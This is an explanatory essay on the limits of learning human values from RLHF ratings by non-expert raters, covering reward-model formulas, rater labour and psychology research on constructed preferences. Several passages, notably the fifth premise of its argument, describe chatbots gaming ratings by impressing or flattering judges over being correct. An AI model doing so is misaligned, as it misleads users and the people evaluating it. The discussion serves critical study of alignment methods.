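# Limits of learning human values from repeated feedback by non-expert raters

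## How human ratings become an AI system's goal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its answers. People compare or score answers, a second program learns to predict those judgments, and developers adjust the AI system until its answers get high predicted scores. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing programs by asking people which of two clips of Atari play they preferred. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022.

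Developers turned to RLHF because they could not write down what they wanted. Nobody has a formula for a kind reply or a clear explanation, but most people can tell which of two replies they like better. A core intuition for why RLHF works, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The larger hope is that enough choices between replies will reveal what people value, but that depends on people's reasons for each choice.

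### From one choice to a trained model

A user might ask a chatbot whether to tell a friend that the friend's business plan is bad. The chatbot can answer because developers have already trained a base model, which only continues text, on example conversations.

The chatbot writes two answers, one recommending blunt honesty and the other suggesting asking the friend some gentle questions first. A rater, someone a company pays or asks to compare or score such answers, reads both and picks one. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers it. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale that didn't allow ties. Lambert notes that developers usually reduce even these detailed ratings to a choice of one answer over the other before training. The rater only compares the two answers, so the chosen one may not be good, and both may be wrong.

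Developers collect many such choices and fit a reward model to them. This is typically a language model with a small added layer that makes it output a single number for any prompt and answer, instead of text. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to fit InstructGPT's reward model. Developers build reward models because they can score answers that no person has read.

In the next step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot answers a new set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score for drifting far from the starting model, because the scores become unreliable on text unlike anything the raters compared. Training pushes the chatbot toward higher scores without ever giving it a description of what the raters care about.

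After this the chatbot writes differently, so the old comparisons fit its answers less well. Developers then ask raters to compare answers from the current model, refit the reward model and train the chatbot again. Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 such stages.

### The formula inside a reward model

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B. Then

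P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number, here the gap between two scores, into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to every score changes none of these percentages, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

Fitting a reward model uses the formula in reverse, to infer score gaps from raters' choices. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the score gap that best fits their choices is about 1. A reward model has to score thousands of pairs, so developers adjust it to make the whole set of observed choices as probable as they can. They do this by minimizing a total penalty, to which each comparison adds −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the model currently scores A higher than B by 1, a rater who picks A adds 0.31 to the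 total and a rater who picks B adds 1.31. When a rater picks B, training reduces the penalty by moving the two scores closer together.

The formula reflects a simple picture of the rater's mind, in which each answer already has a score before the rater is asked to compare them. The rater perceives each score with a little random error and picks the answer whose score looks higher. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula along these lines, as the probability that one answer's score is higher than the other's under particular assumptions about how the scores vary. In the classical version, the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.

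Treating the fitted scores as a record of what raters prefer therefore requires two assumptions. The first is that a score exists before the rater is asked. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states this formally as the existence of a function r* that gives the choice probabilities for every prompt and every pair of answers. The second is that choices depart from the score only through random error, which cancels out as more independent ratings are averaged. The formula has no term for systematic error, which shifts choices in the same direction each time and so remains after averaging.

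*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further conditions, including that preferences are transitive, that a single number captures them, and that it doesn't matter which annotator answers. It says these conditions often fail in practice. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can match those preferences. The usual justification for a single score is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which guarantees that one exists for any person whose preferences meet a short list of conditions. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert argues that essentially none of those conditions hold in RLHF.

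*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) offers a more modest reading, in which the score stands for whatever aspects of an answer the annotator happens to use on the sampled material, and the formula is a local approximation. On this reading, a reward model is a tool for predicting choices, which may be enough for a developer who only wants a more agreeable chatbot. The assumption about prior scores matters once someone treats the scores as evidence of human values.

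### Who the raters are

Companies mostly hire raters through vendors. Buyer and vendor agree on long written instructions, and the data then arrive in weekly batches. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, as running for about six weeks. A feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", October 2026), described thousands of workers at firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI who write example replies for a helpful assistant and score its best answers. Mercor, a newer firm, says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists among such workers corporate staff facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with a side gig on top of a full-time job, and recent holders of advanced degrees.

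Raters' working conditions affect what their ratings mean. One worker, whom 凤凰网 calls Katya, had worked in content marketing until AI took over much of it. On her first Mercor project, she wrote questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria without learning whose model she was training. On her next, she judged real conversations for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be practising their English from Malaysia and Vietnam. The training call started 45 minutes after she signed the contract, on a Sunday evening, and she worked until she could not stay awake.

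Her ratings of tone were not the users' own, and they may not have fully reflected her own views either, since raters work to a client's criteria. Lambert considers it an open question whether professional raters follow the instructions or their own values. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, adds that a reward model fitted to pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors implicitly combines their views in some way, and that the result is not the same as society's preferences.

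Many raters are also non-experts, meaning they could not reliably do the task they are judging, or check it unaided. A tax lawyer, for example, is an expert when rating a tax memo but not when rating a proof in topology. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and 凤凰网 reports that chatbots trained on ratings became good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much practical use.

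That complaint helped make human ratings just one of several sources of training signal by 2026. Where a program can check the result, such as whether code runs, developers train on that check. Where it cannot, they have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for good work in their field, which a language model can then use to grade answers. Language models also do much of the simple comparison between answers. By Lambert's figures, a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent.

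Human comparisons are still used. Lambert reports that leading companies regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, though outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models. Grading still matters a good deal to how a system turns out. OpenAI attributes the better alignment of GPT-6 Astra partly to the grading used during reinforcement learning. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are high in noise and low in bias, while AI data are low in noise and high in bias. The claim that human data are low in bias most needs testing.

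### What "repeated feedback" means

"Repeated feedback" can mean three different activities. In one, a developer shows the same rater the same two answers again, a week later or in a different order, to test whether the rater's judgment is consistent. Asking again may also change that judgment, and Lambert lists how repetitive labelling shifts a rater's preferences among the open questions.

A developer can instead average ratings from many people. Individual mistakes then tend to cancel out, but the average also combines ratings that differ because people disagree, not because anyone made a mistake.

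A developer can collect human ratings once or in successive rounds as the model changes. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses one fixed set of comparisons, from online RLHF, which gathers new ones during training. In online RLHF, raters compare different answers in each round, and earlier ratings help shape the later answers.

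Each row of a standard dataset holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The basic formula for learning from these rows does not include who judged, when, or how often that person had judged before, so one rater's second judgment counts the same as another rater's first. Whether more feedback helps therefore depends on whether it comes from new raters or from the same raters judging again.

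### The argument against relying on repeated feedback

The case has five premises.

1. On many value questions, raters form their preference while answering. The result is a constructed preference, one that a person puts together on the spot, partly out of features of the question. A rater who had never weighed tact against bluntness before seeing the two answers about the business plan had no earlier score for the choice to reflect.

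2. More ratings do not remove the influence of how someone put the question. If the instructions or the layout of the screen push every rater the same way, the push is a systematic error, and it is as large in the average of a million ratings as in the average of ten.

3. Asking again can make answers consistent without making them right. A rater may remember the earlier choice, or hit on a rule of thumb and keep to it.

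4. Choices alone do not show which part of them is value and which part is mistake. One rater picks the gentle answer out of regard for the friendship. Another picks it after failing to notice that it leaves out the risk of bankruptcy. Both choices become the same label, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related point that the training objective uses only the label, with no information about which qualities of the answer decided it.

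5. Training on ratings rewards influencing the judge. Whatever raises the score becomes more likely, and an answer can raise its score by being better or by making a better impression.

The conclusion is that developers cannot rely on repeated feedback alone to recover the true goal, meaning whatever the ratings are supposed to be evidence of, which could be any of several things. This leaves open whether feedback could work in combination with other methods, such as scalable oversight, the general name for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. Ratings could also be informative about a great deal and still fail on the questions where an error would do serious harm.

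Even if raters held settled views on every question and had no need to construct preferences on the spot, a chatbot could still be rewarded for impressing them. A settled view can be mistaken, and the chatbot could gain by playing to the mistake. Constructed preferences are a problem mainly for questions of value, while the reward for impressing the judge applies equally to questions of fact whenever the judge is a non-expert.

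## Preferences formed in the act of answering

The first premise of the argument is that raters often form a preference while answering a question about it. Psychologists and economists have debated this idea since the early 1970s, mostly using gambles, consumer goods and political opinions. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews much of this work and opens with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The formula inside a reward model assumes that raters are like the first umpire and perceive a score the answer already has. If they are like the third, the answer has no score until someone asks for one.

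### What counts as a constructed preference

According to *Values and preferences* (2011), researchers who call a preference "constructed" can mean that it changes with context or that a person calculates it while choosing. The review concludes that all preferences change with context, and that people calculate many of them, to varying degrees.

A constructed preference is formed on the spot, and it changes with features of the question that have no bearing on the merits of the options. Neither forming an answer on the spot nor changing it with context would trouble a developer by itself. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 calculates the answer on the spot but gets 408 however the question is worded. A preference for carrying an umbrella only when it rains changes with context, but for a good reason.

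Theories of rational choice require invariance, meaning that a person's ranking of two options should not depend on the description of the options (description invariance) or the method of asking (procedure invariance). Experimenters therefore test whether people form preferences as they answer by asking for the same ranking in two equivalent ways.

Suppose a user who has been coughing for a month asks a chatbot whether to worry. A confident answer says that this is the tail end of a cold and will clear up, while a cautious one says that a cold is the likely cause but a cough this long is worth showing to a doctor. A company has 100 raters judge the two answers several times. In some rounds they see both answers together and pick the better one, and in others they see each answer alone and score it out of ten. A rater with a constructed preference might pick the cautious answer when comparing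 the two, because safety is an easy reason to give, yet score the confident answer higher when reading it alone, because clear advice is pleasant to read. Each result would recur whenever the company reused that format.

Random error produces a different pattern. A rater who had already settled on caution but sometimes clicks the wrong button might favour the cautious answer nine times in ten in either format. Ignorance of a fact can look like a firm preference. A rater who doesn't know that doctors want to hear about a cough that has lasted this long may favour the confident answer every time in both formats, then switch permanently to the cautious one after learning the fact.

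A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view. A bored rater picks one of two answers, and the pick doesn't predict what the same rater will pick next week. Non-attitudes can be hard to distinguish from preferences constructed while answering, since a rater with no view may still tend to pick the answer on the left. A rater who misread the question, perhaps as asking which answer is more polite, can be perfectly consistent until someone rewords the instructions, and will then usually reject the earlier picks.

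Raters may also disagree with each other. Some think a chatbot should err towards sending people to the doctor, while others think it should avoid alarming them, and each rater keeps the same view in every format.

Most of these differences are not visible in a standard dataset. If each rater judges only once, a 50–50 split could come from 100 people guessing or from two groups of 50 with firm, opposing views. To tell these apart, a developer needs repeated judgments from the same people. To detect preferences that raters form while answering, the developer also needs to ask the question in a second way.

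### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) used this kind of double questioning in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They gave 173 male undergraduates pairs of imaginary bets, each made up of a safe bet and a long shot with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average payoff of $3.94. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

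Anyone with a settled ranking should ask more for the bet they would rather play. Yet 127 of the 173 students asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Students rarely chose the long shot and then asked more for the safe bet, and 144 never did. Indifference doesn't explain the result, because students rated their preference for the chosen bet equally strong whether or not their prices later contradicted the choice.

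Careless answers might still have been to blame, so Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what random error alone would produce. Let p be the probability that a student truly favours the safe bet, in choosing and pricing alike, and suppose that each task has its own rate of mistakes. Four combinations of answers are possible, and in the first experiment they occurred in these proportions:

| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
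|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | a = 8.5% | b = 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | c = 3.1% | d = 45.9% |

The error rates cancel out of the following ratio, which leaves

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The product p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, which it reaches when p is one half. The three experiments gave values between 0.27 and 0.315, so no value of p fits. Even with p at one half, random error should make b and c equal, but here one is almost fourteen times the other.

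The third experiment had only 14 students, but it gave them good reason to be careful. They played for real money on a roulette wheel, and they made each choice and named each price three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the final one. Six still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so some of the time. The experimenter then interviewed 11 students who had reversed and tried to talk them out of it. Six gave way after a little persuasion. Three more changed their answers only after the experimenter explained how trading the same bets with them in a circle could drain their points. Two refused to change anything, insisting that both sets of answers reflected their true feelings. One student said the discrepancy came from using "two different models" for the two tasks.

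In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with gamblers at a Las Vegas casino. In a typical pair, a safe bet and a long shot were each worth nine chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had just chosen the safe bet, 87% still priced the long shot higher.

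The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier work, including that psychologists had run it, and controlled for them, but the reversals remained. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in artificial markets by combining repetition and feedback with harsh penalties for inconsistency.

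People may still have a settled ranking of the bets, which the pricing question distorts when they report it. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this by also having people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. Only about 10% of the reversals came from people whose choices were circular. The rest came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, most often because people had priced the long shot above the cash they would have taken in its place. This shows where the discrepancy arises, but not which answer is wrong. Slovic warns against assuming that the choice shows the "true" preference and that only the price is biased. Fitting a reward model to comparisons makes that assumption by default, because the only data are choices.

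### Answers to surveys, wordings and pairs

Answers to political surveys showed a different kind of inconsistency. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse analysed a study in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Converse estimated from voting records that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

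Answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 as well as answers from 1958 did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers would have predicted less well. Converse proposed that some people held a fixed view while the rest answered at random. This fitted the answers almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power, and somewhat less well for the other questions. If it held for a typical question, a match rate of 13 in 20 would mean that 30% of people had a firm view and 70% were guessing, with half of the guessers matching their earlier answer by luck.

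Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that the questions were vague. People with real opinions could have trouble matching them to the wording, and once Achen allowed for such measurement error, opinions looked much more stable. Converse had anticipated part of this objection. People who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews gave much steadier answers to the standard question on it, which suggests the wording was clear enough for those who cared. The dispute is over how many people had no opinion. The gambling results don't depend on it, because guesses would scatter in both directions, and the students' prices nearly all departed from their choices in the same direction.

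Wording can also shift answers in a consistent direction. In an experiment published in 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between the same two programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

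The two wordings describe the same outcomes, but some readers may not understand them that way. David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200. To the extent that he is right, people answered differently because they interpreted the questions differently, more than because they formed their preferences while answering.

Christopher Hsee and colleagues studied how people's judgments differ when they see options together rather than one at a time, which bears more directly on how companies collect ratings. In a 1996 experiment, Hsee asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $27 for the larger one and $19 for the smaller. Among people who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary offered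 $24 and those shown the larger offered $20. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they have another to compare it with.

Raters usually see two answers side by side, while the user typically sees one. A rater might notice that the confident answer about the cough doesn't mention a doctor only because the cautious answer does. Here the comparison gives the rater better information, which is a decent argument for trusting it over a score given to one answer alone. But a comparison can also make a trivial difference, such as an extra paragraph, look more important than any user would find it.

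### How a question sets the weights

The leading explanation of these results is that people know roughly which features they like but have no fixed weights for them, so the question helps to set the weights. Suppose a rater sees the cautious answer as 8 out of 10 for safety and 4 for clarity, and the confident answer as 5 for safety and 8 for clarity. If safety counts double, the cautious answer wins by 20 to 18. If the two count equally, the confident answer wins by 13 to 12. The preference reverses because the weights change, even though the rater perceives the answers in the same way.

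Slovic describes two ways the form of a question can change how much weight people give each feature of an option. One is compatibility, which means that a feature counts for more when it comes in the same units as the response. When people are asked to price a bet in dollars, they start from the dollars they could win and adjust downwards for the odds, usually by too little. This inflates the price of a long shot, which has a large prize and needs a large adjustment. If the explanation is right, reversals should be less common when the prizes aren't money. When experimenters offered prizes such as a week's pass to the cinema or dinner for two, the rate fell from 41% to 24%. This supports compatibility as a cause, though the remaining 24% suggests that something else also causes many reversals.

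The other is prominence, the tendency to choose the option that is better on the feature one considers most important, partly because that choice is easy to justify. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two highway safety programs, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. Asked to choose, 67% of people took the program that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programs equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen that program. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* offers a more general account, in which people give the most important feature more weight when the task is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal.

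The effect also appears with subjects closer to what people ordinarily call values. In one experiment that Slovic describes, 41% of respondents chose cleaner air over a better computer and then put a higher cash value on the computer. They may have chosen cleaner air because it seemed nobler, and priced the computer higher because computers have familiar prices.

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1992), in *Behavioral Decision Research*, likewise treat judgment and choice as constructive, with people adapting a range of decision strategies to the task. People may ignore small differences, drop whatever the options have in common, or bring in a new consideration that makes one option look better all round. A rater who is short of time may therefore weigh two answers differently from one who isn't, even if both care about the same things.

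If the prominence effect applies to ratings of AI answers, raters who consider safety the most important quality should favour cautious answers more when forced to choose between answers than when asked how much clarity they would give up for a little more safety. The company's written instructions could have a similar effect by stating which quality matters most.

### The case for lasting preferences

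In 2008 the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson, whose own experiments had supported the idea that people construct preferences when asked for them, argued that the field had taken this idea too far. His article, "Will I Like a 'Medium' Pillow?", is named after a label that tells buyers little about whether they will sleep well on the pillow. Simonson argued that people struggle to judge such things in absolute terms, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. If he is right, much of the evidence for constructed preferences would show that people are bad at evaluating descriptions, which they could be even if they had quite definite tastes.

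Simonson also objected that some of the best-known experiments used unusual tasks, that their results may have come partly from the effects they were meant to demonstrate, and that researchers drew sweeping conclusions from them. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008) largely agree in *The Synthesis of Preference*, and add that most studies measure immediate effects without checking whether they last or survive repeated choices.

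Simonson proposed that people have "inherent" preferences as well as constructed ones. Inherent preferences are lasting dispositions that exist before anyone tests them. They can be dormant, and can even concern things that don't yet exist. One of Simonson's examples is the Nintendo Wii's motion-sensitive remote, which people could like immediately although nobody had asked for it. On this view, inherent preferences have most influence when people are paying less attention to comparisons, especially when they are using the product. They would affect someone's opinion of a pillow more after a week of sleeping on it than in the shop.

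Kivetz and colleagues go further and argue that the experiments on construction presuppose lasting preferences. A standard demonstration adds a decoy, an option that is worse than A in every respect but not worse than B in every respect, and more people then choose A. The decoy could not work on someone who didn't already want more of the good features. They cite a formula by Tversky and Simonson that makes room for both influences:

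V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S).

Here v(x) is the value a person places on option x regardless of context, g(x, S) is what the set of options S adds to it, and θ is the weight of the context. When θ is zero, only v(x) counts, and the larger θ is, the more the other options affect the value of x. The practical question is how large θ is for a given kind of judgment. Kivetz and colleagues concede that it is currently hard to test whether a particular choice came from an inherent or a constructed preference. For example, an immediate liking for a pillow could come from a dormant taste or from the lighting in the shop.

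*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) replies that the two sides are less opposed than Simonson suggested. Theories of construction have always allowed for stable preferences, and some of their leading proponents had written a decade earlier that people have firm preferences for some objects. The paper also calls the notion of an inherent preference unclear. It disputes the special status of experience, because context can affect how much people enjoy a thing as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. Using the pillow at home therefore doesn't remove the influence of context.

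Experiments on learning show how a constructed preference can become stable. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) used annoying noises because they wanted a subject on which nobody had prior tastes. They paid 84 students to take part. The noises varied in loudness, length and the number of points they earned. One group only read descriptions of the noises, and a second also heard them. A third made easy choices, in which one noise was plainly better, and a fourth made hard trade-offs, such as enduring a louder noise for more points. All the students then worked through 45 new pairs of noises. Preferences stabilized fastest among those who had faced hard trade-offs. Two further studies found that making a choice, and making choices repeatedly, also increased stability.

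Stability of this kind doesn't show that the preference was there to begin with. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* reports that people who chose from sets containing a decoy learned how much weight to give each feature, then used the same weights in later choices. A rater could similarly learn to prefer cautious answers from a series of pairs in which the cautious answer happened to be better written, and then apply that preference consistently for months.

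Simonson seems right that people bring lasting dispositions to a choice, and that the experimenters picked conditions in which these would have little influence. But this helps only a little in interpreting a dataset of ratings. A rater's lasting wish for good medical advice doesn't determine how much reassurance is worth giving up for a little more safety, which is the trade-off the rater has to make.

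### Where construction is likely

The two sides nearly agree on when construction matters most. Slovic limits the idea to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Hoeffler and Ariely hold that people construct preferences when they are new to a subject and rely on stable ones as they gain experience. They compare someone buying a first baby stroller, who can't yet say whether heavier is better, with a parent who has pushed a heavy one and wants a light one.

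Comparisons are also harder when features conflict. If one answer about the cough is both safer and clearer, the rater does not have to weigh safety against clarity, and any sensible way of asking should give the same result. Many comparisons between AI answers are probably like this, with one answer accurate and readable and the other neither. When the safer answer is less clear, the result depends on how much the rater values safety relative to clarity, which the rater may never have had reason to decide.

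Raters also cannot learn from the results of an answer, because they do not see what happens after the user follows the advice. A rater can compare cautious and confident medical answers for a year without finding out whether any of the users recovered. Raters do experience an answer's tone and readability, so on Simonson's view their ratings of those qualities should be more dependable.

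## How stable people's judgments of AI answers are

Findings about gamblers and buyers of second-hand dictionaries may not apply to people who rate AI answers. Raters read finished texts, and many differences between those texts, such as a wrong date or a missing step, have little to do with taste. The first premise therefore needs testing on raters themselves.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two public datasets for cases where one person had scored nearly the same thing twice. They concluded that much RLHF training treats noise as a record of human values. Some of the reversals they found are striking, but their main figures overstate the problem because, in many of the pairs they counted, the two things scored were not really the same.

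### One rater, two similar items

The PRISM dataset holds conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants wrote an opening message, read replies from up to four models and rated each reply on a slider running from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants did not see. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, writing two replies at each turn for the participant to score.

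The other dataset contains ratings of harm. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100. A language model wrote the requests in sets of eleven. Each set covered one topic and ranged from innocent to plainly dangerous, and the final list contained at most two requests from any set.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured the similarity of two prompts with a program that turns text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A similarity of 1 means that the lists match. The researchers paired prompts that the same person had scored, requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody scored an identical prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences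 in each dataset. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

Even a perfectly steady rater would fail this test on some pairs. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had the same prompt, but only 65 also had the same reply. In the other 71, the person scored two different texts.

The 673 pairs in PluriHarms come from just seven pairs of prompts, each scored by 90 to 100 people. In four of the seven, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. In one of these four, the first prompt asks how a named school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. People scored the request for personal details 23 points higher on average, in line with the researchers' judgment. Under the appendix's definitions, which fit the totals better than those in the main text,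 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs are cases where someone gave the higher score to the prompt the researchers judged more harmful.

The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, almost three times the pooled rate of 20%. The appendix also reports a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same threshold of 0.9, and the median probably comes from that pool, since 54.9% of its pairs were inconsistent. The median could also exceed the pooled rate if a few people with many pairs were unusually consistent, but the larger pool is a simpler explanation.

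That pool probably includes different replies to the same message. An opening message with four replies gives six pairs with identical prompts, and anyone who found one reply excellent and another poor would count as inconsistent. The rate also stays at about 54% or 55% whether the program requires a similarity of 0.6 or identical prompts. If people were responding inconsistently to the same content, the rate should fall as the content becomes more alike. The 56.4% may therefore mostly reflect people telling good replies from bad ones.

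### Careless raters and raters with no view

Better evidence comes from 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, in which one person scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt twice. The two scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another gave 89 and 15 to a correct answer about geocaching, a treasure-hunting game. A non-committal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54.

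Ghafouri and colleagues labelled 25 of the 44 items as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task, and one as a real but unsettled preference. They chose these labels by reading the items, without questioning the raters. They reasoned that nobody has a stable preference about a greeting, so they labelled all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. Because they used the type of content to choose the label, some match between the two was inevitable, yet they present the close match as support for their categories.

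A careless rater could produce the same scores as one with no view. Someone who thinks a greeting is fine may not bother to place the slider precisely. Four of the nine PRISM examples that the researchers describe in detail include a score of exactly 50, which is what the computer would record if the slider started in the middle and the person never moved it. Some identical replies may also have appeared together. After the opening turn, participants scored two replies from the same model side by side, and a model can easily write the same "You're welcome" twice. A participant who noticed might have scored one and ignored the other.

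Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who pass attention checks and score unambiguous items consistently are still inconsistent on other items. A few bad workers are therefore unlikely to be the cause, but conscientious people also hurry through greetings, so haste could still explain some of the inconsistency. Researchers could test this by showing raters both scores they gave an item and asking which one they meant. Raters who had slipped could correct the mistake, while those with no view would have no basis for choosing.

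The first premise is about questions of value, but only four of the 44 items concerned contested values. Models produce identical greetings far more often than identical long answers, so greetings would be prominent in any list of identical replies, however people scored them. The researchers also examined only the identical replies that had received inconsistent scores, so the 44 cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often.

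### The same request in different words

The three remaining pairs of prompts in PluriHarms, which Ghafouri and colleagues judged to be equivalent, are a fairer test of wording. People gave 281 pairs of scores for them. In 70.8% of cases the two scores were within 15 points of each other, and in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. The results varied with the subject:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Scores more than 30 points apart |
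|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app, more than a fifth of people changed their score by over 30 points, yet the average barely moved because the changes went in both directions and cancelled out, as random errors would. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points when the prompt said "manipulating boron levels" instead of overriding "boron control systems", and one person's score went from 100 to 0. The drop in the average looks like a systematic effect of wording.

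However, this may not show that people formed their preferences while answering. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The second reactor prompt asks for a plan to maximize power output, which someone who knows nothing about reactors could take for an ordinary engineering question. That person might firmly believe that helping to sabotage a reactor is wrong but not recognize the request as sabotage. Non-expert raters are especially likely to make this mistake.

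### When inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency differently here. They divided the variance of each person's scores on prompts about one theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected if they had grouped that person's prompts at random, and counted a low ratio as consistent.

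They then repeatedly drew panels of five people and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11 prompts. The published 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two results, 28 out of 150. Many of these verdicts were close to begin with, because Li and colleagues had deliberately filled their list with borderline cases, aiming to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three of the eleven levels of harm.

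A high ratio can also reflect careful judgment rather than inconsistency, since prompts on one theme may range from harmless to dangerous. A rater who scores everything about self-harm as dangerous gets a lower ratio than one who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a request for methods. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues infer that unstable judgments push verdicts towards leniency. Some of the lenient raters may instead have been drawing finer distinctions. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

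### Swapping the chosen answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how well raters keep track of their own choices by misleading them about what they had chosen. Psychologists call the failure to notice that one's choice has been switched "choice blindness". In a 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and objected at the time to only 13% of the switches.

Wu asked 50 people recruited online to compare 20 pairs of short chatbot answers each. After half of these choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for the person's reasons. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer the person had rejected. People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

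In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer that explained the link with the planet Venus. The next page displayed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant defended that answer as "specific and accurate".

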